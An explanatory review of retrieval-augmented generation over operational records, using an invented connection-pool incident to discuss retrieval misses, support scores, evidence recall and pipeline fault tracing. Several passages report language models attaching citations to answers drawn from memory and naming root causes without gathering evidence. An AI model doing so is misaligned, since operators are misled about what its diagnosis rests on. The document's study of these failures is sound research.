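# Grounding language-model answers in noisy operational data: how retrieval-augmented generation fails and what improves it

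## Retrieval-augmented generation and the records of running systems

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents that were not part of its training. A program searches a store of records for material relevant to the question and copies it into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from that material. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe RAG as combining two kinds of memory. Parametric memory is the knowledge stored in the model's numerical weights during training, and the second kind is the outside store, which people can read, correct and replace without retraining the model.

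Retrieval-augmented generation is useful to people who run computer systems, networks and plants because, when something breaks, the answer is usually in the last few minutes of data, which no model's weights contain. Operational data consists of telemetry, which is data a system produces about itself, and the written records staff keep, such as tickets and repair instructions. An incident is any event that interrupts a service or makes it worse, and root cause analysis is the search for the original fault behind the symptoms. Operators want a model's help mainly with root cause analysis, and almost as much with deciding what to do next.

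### A constructed incident

In an invented example, an engineer at an online shop changes one setting of payment-gw, the service that takes card payments, at 14:02. The change shrinks the service's database connection pool, the set of open connections it keeps ready for requests, from 200 connections to 20. Twenty are enough when traffic is light, but when it is heavy, requests have to wait for a free connection, and some wait until the caller gives up. By 14:05, the time within which 99% of checkout requests finish (p99) has risen from 180 ms to 4 s. The logs fill with 40,000 lines containing "timeout calling payment-gw". An alert goes off, and the engineer on call asks a language model what is wrong.

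The table gives one invented sample of each kind of record in the shop's store. The weaknesses in the last column follow Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of language models in network and IT operations.

| Record | What it holds | Sample | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Messages about single events | `2026-11-12T14:05:07Z ERROR checkout-7f9c: timeout calling payment-gw` | Noise, little fixed structure |
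| Metric | A measurement over time | `1794492300 checkout latency_p99_ms 4000` | Different faults leave much the same curve |
| Trace | The path of one request through the services | `trace 8c1f: checkout > payment-gw POST /charge 3987 ms ERROR` | Gaps, because systems keep only a sample |
| Ticket | A reported problem and its outcome | "Checkout slow, timeouts calling payment-gw. Cause: expired certificate. Renewed." | Ambiguous wording |
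| Change record | What someone altered, and when | `CHG-20817 14:02 payment-gw db.pool.max 200 -> 20` | Drift between the record and the live system |
| Runbook | Written instructions for a known kind of incident | "Timeouts on payment-gw: restart payment-gw." | Steps that are out of date |

The runbook is a year old, and following it makes matters worse because the restart cuts off payments in progress and payment-gw comes back with the same 20 connections. The ticket matches the alert almost word for word, but today's certificate is valid, so renewing it would not help. The right action is to roll back the change by setting the pool back to 200, but the record that points to this fix shares only the name payment-gw with the alert.

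In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) studied a year of incidents in Microsoft's email service and noted that incidents with the same type of alert show similar symptoms but may have different root causes.

### From the question to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the records into chunks, typically of 100 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The program stores these embeddings in a vector database.

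When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a list of numbers *q*, and the retriever returns the *k* chunks whose embeddings *d* are most similar to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the alert becomes (4, 3, 0), the old certificate ticket (4, 4, 1) and the change record (0, 2, 5). The ticket scores 28 / (5 × 5.74), about 0.97, and the change record scores 6 / (5 × 5.39), about 0.22. If the system retrieves only the five highest-scoring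 records (*k* = 5) and the store holds a few more tickets about timeouts, the change record never reaches the model. Kim et al. (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, regard retrieval as the system's main decision point because it determines which parts of the store the model can use.

Comparing embeddings is fast but crude, because the embedding model has to compress each chunk before any question is asked. Many pipelines therefore add a reranker, commonly a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a chunk together and scores the pair. This tends to give better results but takes more computation. According to *Derivation Prompting* (2026), a cross-encoder has to run once for every chunk, while the embedding method needs a single run for the question. Running a cross-encoder over a whole store is impractical, so pipelines first use embeddings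 to select candidates and then rerank only those. A sample pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retrieves 200 candidates, reranks them and keeps the top 8. A good reranker might move the change record into those 8, but only if it was among the 200.

The last stage is the generator, the language model that receives the question, the remaining chunks and some instructions (to cite a source for each claim, for example) and writes the answer. Some pipelines also start with a rewriter, which rephrases the question to make it easier to search for. Every stage can go wrong. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,500 runs of five open-source pipelines and found at least one faulty stage in 37% of the runs. Of the 357 runs that ended in a wrong answer, 71% had a fault somewhere before the generator, so a better generator would still have received faulty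 input in those runs.

### Agents that run their own queries

The pipeline above runs once, in a fixed order, and finishes searching before the model starts analyzing the problem. An agent is a language model that chooses and runs queries or other tools over several steps, reading each result before it picks the next. In the shop's case, an agent could look up the latency curve, find the jump at 14:05, and query for every change to payment-gw in the preceding hour. That query filters on a name and a time, so it returns the pool change however the record is worded.

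Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticRAG*, compared a single search with an agent at Microsoft. They gave a model tools for searching a document store, finding a phrase inside a document, opening a document at a chosen line, and summarising its notes when they grew too long. Their hardest test of retrieval was BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions from the StackExchange forums, scored by recall at rank one (roughly, how often the first document is a right one). The single search reached 8.4%, and the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 49.6%. This gap somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because Microsoft built that search engine for speed and scale; the best embedding model in the comparison reached 27.8%. The agent also used 52,300 tokens per question, against 20,400 for the single search.

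Those documents were web pages. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using a model to diagnose failures from telemetry. It uses 90 recorded failures from eight public datasets, all in systems built from microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. In one set-up, the model received a prepared package of evidence and had to answer in a single call. In another, it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wrote its own code to analyse the raw files. Averaged over three mid-tier models of 2026, the single call ranked a true root cause first in 65% of cases, and Codex did so in 77%.

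The single call does fairly well there, but it had help that ordinary RAG lacks. A program had already processed all the telemetry and assembled the metrics that changed, per-minute statistics from the traces and a summary of the logs. The scores of five published agents whose designers had fixed part of the investigation in advance are more surprising, ranging from 16% to 53%. One of them, FoA, can only choose among the steps of built-in procedures, so it never reads the logs when the procedure it has matched has no step for them. Letting the model decide what to look at seems to improve results, and a system can be called an "agent" even if it gives the model very little of that freedom.

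An agent can search records without embeddings. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026) had agents answer 116 questions about long conversation histories using either grep, which searches for exact strings, or vector retrieval. Grep generally scored higher, though the scores depended heavily on the software around the model. Conversations differ considerably from server logs, but grep may also suit operators' questions, which often involve an exact name.

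### History

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave RAG its name. Its system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words, ranked them by the inner product of their vectors with the question's vector, and trained the question encoder and the generator together. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it gave the exact answer 44.5% of the time, against 36.6% for the best model that answered from its weights alone. The first large study of language models on cloud incidents, *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), did not use retrieval. It fine-tuned GPT-3 models on the titles and summaries of 44,340 Microsoft incidents, and the engineers who had handled the incidents rated the best model's root causes 2.88 out of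 5 for correctness. Studies that used retrieval followed within months. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to five similar past incidents, and *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) retrieved examples from a store of 98,308. Incident owners rated the answers from Zhang and colleagues' system 43.5% higher for correctness than those from a fine-tuned GPT-3.

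### Why these records are harder than an encyclopedia

Research on RAG has mostly stayed close to the tasks Lewis and colleagues began with. Of the 128 much-cited studies that Brown and colleagues reviewed, 43% cover general knowledge tasks and open question answering, and only one has networking as its main field. Operational records have almost none of the properties of an encyclopedia article, which has a subject and a title, is written for readers who know nothing about the subject, and states each fact once or twice.

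The records of running systems are enormous. Each failure that Bi and colleagues used comes with between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry. Failures in the first version of OpenRCA, a well-known public collection, come with about 571,000 rows each. Eight retrieved chunks of 1,000 tokens hold perhaps 250 log lines.

Worse, the 250 may all be the same line. The 40,000 timeout messages in the shop's logs differ in little except their timestamps, so their embeddings are nearly identical, and if one ranks high, thousands do. Tickets repeat as well, because one severe outage can set off hundreds of reports. Ahmed and colleagues started with 123,953 recorded root causes and had 57,520 left after removing exact duplicates. Counting helps more than searching here. For their evidence package, Bi and colleagues reduced log lines to templates and counted each template before and during the incident.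 In one of their cases, a "connection refused" message about a service named inventory rose from 43 to 609, while a routine message about product stock fell from 3,205 to zero. The disappearance of the routine message is a strong clue, but a similarity search over the incident's own logs cannot find it because those logs no longer contain the message.

Identifiers such as `checkout-7f9c` or `8c1f` link one record to another, but they mean almost nothing to a model trained on ordinary prose. They also vary from tool to tool. Bilal and colleagues include inconsistent names among the reasons operators fail to find information in their own systems. If the shop's tracing tool lists the payment service as `PaymentGateway` and the metrics store lists it as `pgw-prod`, an exact search for `payment-gw` misses both.

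A single record is rarely enough. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) points out that logs can show what happened, but explaining why may take monitoring data, a map of the system and an expert's knowledge. Chen and colleagues give an example from the email service. The error log read "No such host is known", which looks like a failed name lookup, but neither the log nor the list of program calls beneath it revealed the cause. A count of network sockets did, by showing that one process held 14,923 of the machine's 15,276 UDP sockets, which left none for name lookups.

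People write records in a hurry, which leaves a different kind of gap. The third step in a troubleshooting guide that Chen and colleagues reprint is "You may also check the Poison Message Logs", with no explanation of what to look for. The tickets that Zhang and colleagues collected contained screenshots, which the models of the time could not read, and dumps of program calls more than 10,000 tokens long.

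Differences in time format and time zone cause errors that are harder to notice. In the table above, the log line gives its time in UTC, the metric counts seconds since the start of 1970, and the change record has 14:02 with no time zone. That time is in UTC, but if the change tool had used Central European Time, the record would read 15:02, and the cause of the incident would seem to come 57 minutes after its first symptoms. An engineer or an agent searching for changes before 14:05 would miss it. Bi and colleagues had to standardize all eight of their datasets on UTC before they could compare anything, and had to add time-zone conversion to one of the published agents so that it could run on their data.

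## Supported answers, correct answers, and faults that stay hidden

A model can copy a record accurately and still be wrong about the system. If the shop's change tool had used Central European Time, the records would have supported the claim that the pool change came after the first timeouts, but the claim would have been false. Checking an answer against its records is different from checking it against the system, and neither check shows how the model arrived at the answer.

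### Three properties of an answer

A claim is supported (or grounded) when it follows from the records the model received. It is correct when it is true of the system, whatever the records contain. An answer is faithful when the model derived it from those records. The table applies the first two definitions to the shop's incident. It treats an instruction as a claim that following it is the right thing to do.

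| Answer | Records the model received | Supported | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Restart payment-gw." | Timeout logs, runbook | Yes | No |
| "Someone shrank the connection pool." | Timeout logs, runbook | No | Yes |
| "CHG-20817 cut the pool from 200 to 20 at 14:02, three minutes before the timeouts." | Timeout logs, change record | Yes | Yes |
| "The database has run out of disk space." | Timeout logs, runbook | No | No |

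"Restart payment-gw" is the most dangerous of these answers because it comes with a source. An engineer who checks the runbook will find the same instruction and will probably follow it.

The answer about a shrunken pool is a lucky guess. Exhausted connection pools are a common cause of timeouts, so a model can produce this answer from its training, without any record of the change. The guess helps if the engineer acts on it, but the engineer can't tell it from an equally confident guess about certificates from the answer alone. The model may well give the same answer next time, even if the cause is different.

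The answer that cites CHG-20817 gives the change and its timing but leaves out the word "because". Two events three minutes apart may not be cause and effect. To support the causal claim, the records would also have to show that all 20 connections were in use and that requests were waiting for a free one. Claims about causes nearly always go a little beyond the records, so it is harder to judge whether a diagnosis is supported than whether a statement about a country's capital is.

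The table has no column for faithfulness because it can't be judged from the answer and the records. The model may have identified the pool as the likely cause from the timeouts alone, then cited the change record afterwards because it fitted that explanation.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) notes that earlier work used "faithfulness" for the extent to which a document supports a statement, a property the paper calls "citation correctness". A product's "faithfulness" score usually measures this support, which does not show an operator whether the product's diagnoses are true.

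### Scoring support

The usual support score is a simple fraction:

$$\text{support score}=\frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of claims in the answer}}$$

Suppose the model receives the timeout logs, the latency metric, the old ticket and the runbook, and answers: "Checkout's calls to payment-gw are timing out. Checkout's p99 latency has reached 4 s. The certificate of payment-gw has expired. The runbook's remedy for these timeouts is a restart." The logs support the claim about timeouts, the metric supports the figure of 4 s, and the runbook supports the claim about the remedy. Nothing supports the claim about the certificate, because the ticket concerns an earlier incident. The score is 3/4, or 0.75.

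That is a fairly high score for an answer with a false diagnosis and a harmful remedy. The score gives every claim the same weight, so four more harmless facts copied from the logs would raise it to 7/8 without making the answer better. Deleting the diagnosis would raise it to a perfect 1, but the engineer would still restart the service. Operators would learn more from separate scores for the diagnosis and the proposed action.

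Citations have the same weakness. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model was asked how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, was in a coma. It cited sources for the word "novel" and for the title, which was already in the question, but none for the answer, "three months". A score averaged over the citations in that response leaves out the only fact the user asked for.

Automatic checkers compute the score in two steps. A language model first splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own, often several per sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to split 4,903 sentences from summaries into 23,121 claims, an average of 4.7 per sentence.

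Splitting answers into claims seems reliable, at least for ordinary prose. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the original answer, and the model missed three others. Another 13 claims made no sense out of context, typically because they contained a pronoun. For example, a checker can't verify "It fell to 20" without the earlier sentence about the pool.

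In the second step, the checker compares each claim with the records. Many checkers use an entailment model, a classifier that estimates how likely it is that one text implies another. Others prompt a language model to make the same judgment. Checkers commonly test the claim against each retrieved passage and keep the best result.

Most errors occur in this comparison. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim with several parts isn't split up, the model tends to accept the whole claim on evidence for only some of it. It could accept "Payment-gw is timing out because its certificate has expired" this way, since 40,000 log lines confirm the timeouts. The opposite error, rejecting a supported claim, is also likely. Confirming that the pool change came three minutes before the timeouts requires both the change record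 and a log line, so a checker that tests one passage at a time will find neither sufficient.

The human judgements used to test checkers have problems too. *Averaging Bias: Human Faithfulness Annotations are not Locally Faithful* addresses the problem that a label people give to a whole text may not hold for each of its parts. If an annotator marks a five-claim sentence as supported because four of the claims are, a checker that correctly flags the fifth as unsupported will lose points.

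Even so, a support score is more useful than the older method of counting the words an answer shares with a reference answer. That method can give a high score to a wrong diagnosis that uses the right vocabulary.

### Right answers without the evidence

Collections of test incidents have mostly scored only the final answer, and many of their incidents are easy to guess. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) examined popular public collections and found that in most cases a program could identify the service at fault by picking the one with the most prominent symptoms. In the shop's incident, the errors and the latency curve both come from checkout, so this method would wrongly pick checkout.

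*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labels the path from each fault to the visible symptom, to test whether models trace a fault or merely name it. Researchers had deliberately caused the faults in its 500 cases, so the labelling could start from a known cause and work forwards to the symptom. For the shop, the path would start at the pool setting, pass through requests waiting inside payment-gw and calls timing out in checkout, and end at the rise in p99 latency. Working backwards is less reliable, because someone who started from the timeouts could construct an equally plausible path to an expired certificate.

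Fang and colleagues tested 11 frontier models. On average, the models found the exact set of root-cause services in only 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, and connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5%. Roughly one in five answers that named a correct service therefore lacked a sound explanation.

The gap between 20.7% and 76.0% is much larger, and it probably matters more to an engineer during an outage. An answer that listed payment-gw, the database and the network as causes would count towards the 76.0%, even though engineers would have to check all three. Scores that give credit for one correct name make models look far better at diagnosis than they are.

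*Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) applies a stricter test of the evidence and finds a worse result. It assembles 754 cases from two microservice applications and maps the evidence an investigator would need to confirm each fault. GPT-5 named the right root cause without collecting all of that evidence in 33.1% of cases on one application and 29.4% on the other.

The most detailed study of the problem concerns databases. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2027), in *DataTrace*, planted faults in data pipelines, which are chains of tables where each table is computed from earlier ones. In their running example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the right figure is $127 million, and no error message appears. The cause is several tables upstream, where a shifted date makes the exchange-rate table supply the previous day's rates. Because Kwok and colleagues planted the fault, they know which objects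 lie between it and the symptom, and they measure how many of these the agent opened:

$$\text{evidence recall}=\frac{\lvert V\cap\pi^{*}\rvert}{\lvert\pi^{*}\rvert}$$

Here *V* is the set of objects the agent inspected and *π*\* is the set of objects on the accepted path, which in this example are the exchange rates, the payments and the revenue table. Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspected the whole path, so its recall is 1. The other read little more than the revenue figure and a build log, so its recall is 1/3. Kwok and colleagues count any correct answer with a recall below 1/2 as a lucky guess.

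Seven proprietary models from 2026 each made 128 attempts and, on average, named the correct root cause in 48% of them. An average of 18% of each model's correct answers were lucky guesses. This share was barely related to accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy, at 19.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest, at 68.8%, but lucky guesses made up 16.0% of correct answers for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

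"Lucky guess" is a harsh name for some of these answers, because an agent that takes the cause from an error message does have evidence of a kind. All 75 lucky guesses came from cases where the system had raised an explicit error. In the cases where data had gone wrong silently, as in the revenue example, all 105 correct answers met the evidence threshold. In a pilot with renamed columns, the error message included the offending column's name, and GPT-5 got every case right while inspecting only 37% of the path on average. When Kwok and colleagues made the description of the symptom vaguer, both accuracy and the share of lucky guesses fell, which suggests that the agents had been relying on the wording.

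Relying on the wording is unwise in operations because error messages tend to describe what failed last. "Timeout calling payment-gw" includes the right service but nothing about the pool. Similarly, the "No such host is known" message in the Microsoft email incident included nothing about the sockets.

The measure accepts only one path per case, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold. Opening a table also doesn't prove that the agent used its contents.

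Still, evidence recall seems useful for training. Kwok and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, two rounds of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers more when the agent had inspected more of the path. On about 500 held-out tasks, its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of right answers with adequate evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Fine-tuning the same model on recorded examples of correct investigations lowered its accuracy to 17.1%, and about half of the remaining right answers were lucky guesses.

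### Whether the cited record produced the answer

A citation of CHG-20817 suggests that the change record led the model to its diagnosis. Wallat and colleagues consider such a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that supports the answer.

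Post-rationalization matters because it makes the evidence depend on the answer. An engineer who sees a diagnosis and a matching record will reasonably take the match as confirmation. But a large store of tickets contains a match for almost any theory about a timeout, so if the model chose the record because it matched, the match is not evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

To look for this behaviour, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 2024 model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere had trained to give cited answers. They collected answers to real search questions, took short cited phrases from them (such as "Emperor penguin") and added each one to the end of another document. They then asked the question again. The model should not cite a document for a phrase with no facts around it, but it cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random and in 57%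 when it was one the model had considered relevant but had not cited before.

The abstract overstates the result by presenting the 57% as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. The figure is the rate at which one model cited a document because of a phrase planted in it, using the kind of document most likely to cause that error. It is weak evidence of how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, but it does show that the model chose citations partly by matching words. That is a concern for operational data, where thousands of records contain the string "payment-gw" and hardly any explain the incident.

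A more direct test is to change the record and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) did this with six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They picked a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the retrieved passages and the model's answer, replaced it with a false value everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gives the false value must have used the passages, and one that repeats the original value must have answered from memory.

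Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classifiable claims came from the model's memory. In the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose with size, from 1.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, although it is smaller than the largest Qwen model. The four largest models tested still attached citations to between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory.

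These rates depend on how implausible the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Some of the answers the test counts as coming from memory are therefore sensible rejections of an absurd date. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date in the passage and the date from memory, and said the source looked wrong. The test had no category for this better response, which is what an operator would want from a model given a year-old runbook.

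What the model already knows also matters. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages. Where it could produce the value unaided, 13.2% of its claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% where it could not. No model has memorized the shop's pool size, so a figure like "200 to 20" is fairly safe. But every model's training data includes the general idea that timeouts come from expired certificates or exhausted pools, so a model is more likely to draw on memory for the diagnosis than for the details.

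Support checkers did not detect any of this. Abbas and colleagues ran an entailment model over the same claims and measured how well its scores distinguished claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. It averaged 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They attribute this to a model answering from memory and then picking a citation that agrees with its answer. Their set-up suggests the simpler explanation that the entailment model missed the contradiction between claim and passage, because after the substitution no passage contained the remembered value. For Qwen2.5-7B, it even gave the contradicted claims higher scores on average (0.33 against 0.21). A checker that misses a date that is wrong by decades may also miss the difference between a pool of 200 and a pool of 20, so it makes sense to compare numbers and identifiers with a separate exact-match rule.

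Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect claims a model made from memory without editing the passages. Their best signals compared the model's word probabilities with and without the passages, at the position of the disputed value. These signals averaged 0.79 on the same scale, but more than half of the warnings were false alarms, and closed models do not give users these probabilities. The editing test doesn't need them, so an operator could run it on any model by replacing the pool setting in the change record with something harmless, such as a new logging level, and asking again. If the model still named the pool as the cause, the diagnosis had not come from the change record.

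### Finding the stage that failed

Once an answer turns out to be unsupported or wrong, someone has to find out where the pipeline went wrong. The first widely used list of possibilities is in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024), which draws on three projects in research, education and biomedicine. Its seven points are:

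1. The store does not contain the answer.
2. The right document ranks too low for the retriever to return it.
3. The retriever returns the document, but it is lost before the text reaches the model.
4. The model receives the answer and fails to extract it.
5. The answer is in the wrong format.
6. The answer is too general or too specific.
7. The answer is incomplete.

Barnett and colleagues also concluded that a RAG system can only be validated in operation. Their list is still a good first checklist, but it covers little of what happens before the search. In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those used in industry, ran it on questions about finance, law and medicine, and sorted its errors into 16 types. The table groups these types by stage and gives an invented example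 from the shop for each stage.

| Stage | Error types | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | Chunks too small; chunks too large; text cut off from the context that explains it | A chunk reads "restart the service", and the name of the service is in the chunk before |
| Retrieval | Relevant chunks missed; loosely related chunks returned; keywords matched but not the intent | The search returns five timeout tickets and no change record |
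| Reranking | Needed chunks ranked too low; irrelevant chunks ranked too high | The change record is among the 200 candidates but not in the top 8 |
| Generation | Answering when it should abstain; fabrication; overreliance on memory; incomplete answer; misreading; answering a different question; wrong order of events; wrong numbers | The model receives the change record and reports that the pool grew from 20 to 200 |

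In one of their real examples of a chunking error, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country" because the name was in an earlier chunk, so the retriever gave the passage a low score. Runbooks contain many sentences like this because the title names the service and the steps do not repeat it.

In another example, a model was asked how much a company had raised in December 2018 and answered that it had not raised any funds. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model took that to mean there had been none. Someone asking about recent changes in operations could get the same kind of error. If the model's search returns no change records, it may answer "nobody changed payment-gw today".

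The 16 types often occur together, because an early error tends to cause later ones. Leung and colleagues also leave out faults in the stored documents, so their classification doesn't cover the year-old instruction in the shop's runbook. Even if every stage worked perfectly, the system could retrieve that instruction and produce a supported answer that makes the outage worse.

Some faults do not produce a wrong answer. Of the 551 runs in which Naveed and colleagues found a faulty stage, 202 still ended in a correct answer, and these made up 18% of all the correct answers. They give the example of an employee who asks a company chatbot what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the section that defines the term, but the model answers correctly from its training, so nobody notices. The same retriever will fail on a question about the company's own procedures, which no model can answer from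 memory.

A team that tests an assistant with questions such as "what does p99 mean?" can therefore get perfect answers even when its search is broken. Questions about local facts, such as the current pool size of payment-gw, test the search much better.

In production, nobody has a reference answer to compare with, so Naveed and colleagues built a tool, RAGLog, that judges each stage from the traffic between the stages. It reads the record of every call the pipeline makes to a language model, embedding service or database, and works out which stage each call belongs to. It then applies three kinds of check:

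- Fixed rules catch small changes to the question, such as a name or year that disappears when the rewriter rephrases it.
- Embeddings measure how close the retrieved chunks are to the question and whether the reranker moved the closest one down.
- A small language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, answers narrow questions about the run and in most cases gives a confidence from 0 to 100.

The most informative of these narrow questions is where in the pipeline the evidence was lost or changed. The model lists the pieces of information needed to answer the user's question and looks for each one in the retrieved chunks, in the chunks the reranker discarded and in the answer. If a piece is missing from everything the retriever returned, the retriever is probably at fault. If it appears only among the discarded chunks, the fault is probably in the reranker, and if the generator received it but left it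 out or changed it, the fault is probably in the generator. A statistical classifier for each stage then combines the results of all the checks, including those from other stages, into a probability that the stage is faulty.

Naveed and colleagues compared RAGLog with two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, giving all three the same logs and definitions of a fault. They scored each tool by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged stages that were faulty) and recall (the share of faulty stages that the tool flagged).

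| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Claude Code | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Codex | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The agents were usually right when they flagged a stage as faulty, but they missed more than half of the faults. In the generator, where finding a fault means comparing the answer with the retrieved text, Claude Code caught only 36% of the faults and Codex 25%. RAGLog catches more faults but also raises more false alarms, flagging something in 13.6% of the runs that had no fault. Checking a run takes about five seconds and costs about half a cent, so it is practical to check every answer.

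The comparison somewhat favours RAGLog, because its classifiers had learned from 1,000 labelled runs of the same five pipelines, while the agents had no examples. When Naveed and colleagues left a pipeline out of the training data and tested RAGLog on it, F1 fell to 0.67, still ahead of both agents. RAGLog's lead nearly disappeared on faults that the researchers had inserted, where it scored 0.84, Codex 0.82 and Claude Code 0.80. Inserted faults such as a wrong year or a question cut in half are probably easier to spot in a log than the faults pipelines produce on their own, so tools that do well on them may do much worse in daily use.

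The labels are also less certain than a reader might infer from the decimals. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 decided which stages were faulty, with access to the reference answers. They disagreed on 367 of the 1,500 runs, and a third model settled those cases.

A bigger obstacle for operators is that all the runs answered ordinary questions about documents, where it is easy to list what a good answer requires. A question about parental leave, for example, requires a number of days. "Why is checkout slow?" requires a record of a change to the connection pool, but only someone who already suspects the pool would list that record. A checker that looks for a certificate status and an error count could find both in the retrieved records and report that retrieval succeeded, even though the change record was missing.

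## Whether the search can find the right record

A pipeline that answers only from retrieved records can't explain the shop's outage unless its search returns the change record. The usual measure of a search is recall at *k*, the share of the needed records that appear among the first *k* results. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, write it in terms of the set *G* of needed records and the set *S* of returned ones:

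$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{\lvert S_k\cap G\rvert}{\lvert G\rvert}$$

The shop's diagnosis requires at least a timeout message and the change record. If the first five results include the message but not the change record, recall at 5 is 1/2. When each question has a single right record, average recall is the share of questions for which the search found that record.

Recall limits the system's performance because a model that never receives the change record can name the pool only by guessing. If each of 100 incidents has one decisive record and recall at 5 is 0.7, at most 70 of the diagnoses can have proper evidence behind them, however good the model is. The limit is lower when a diagnosis needs several records. If a search always finds only one of the two records needed, its average recall is 0.5, but it never supports a complete diagnosis.

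Answer accuracy can fall far below the cap. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) tested ten search methods on 23,088 questions about figures in 7,318 financial documents. One method found the right document among its first five results for 69.5% of the questions, but GPT-4.1-mini answered only 28.2% correctly from those results. When given the right document directly, the model answered 35.0% correctly.

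Later stages can only use the records that the search returns. Large vector databases save time by searching approximately, which can cause errors. *VecDBLens* (2026) separates these errors from those of the embedding model by also running an exact search. If the embedding model places a question far from its answer, no index can correct this.

### Why a search misses

Sometimes the search fails because the answer isn't in the data it searches. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for the support team of a Romanian government agency, built on 15,073 resolved tickets. Many tickets had only "solved" in the resolution field, while the database script that had fixed the problem was in a technician's note. Importing the notes raised the share of tickets with a script from about 0.7% to about 9%.

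More often the record is there but shares no vocabulary with the question. For example, the alert is about timeouts, but the change record contains `db.pool.max`. Embeddings are meant to handle differences in wording, but a small pool causes timeouts and isn't similar to them in meaning. Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned two embedding models on BRIGHT, where the right documents often share few words with the question. The models memorized pairs without learning what connects them, and their average recall was 0.957 and 0.982 on the training questions but only 0.148 and 0.245 on new ones.

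Error codes, host names and numbers cause the opposite problem, because the question and the record share an exact string that the embedding barely reflects. Staff at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility in Illinois, search for signal names like `S-DCCT:CurrentM`. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues kept a keyword index for such names because embeddings often fail to capture them (*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, 2026). *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) gives examples from code search, scored from 0 to 1 by how high the right files ranked. BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, scored 1.00 and embeddings 0.33 on "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", which contains a rare identifier. On "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which is made of common words, BM25 scored 0 and embeddings 1.00.

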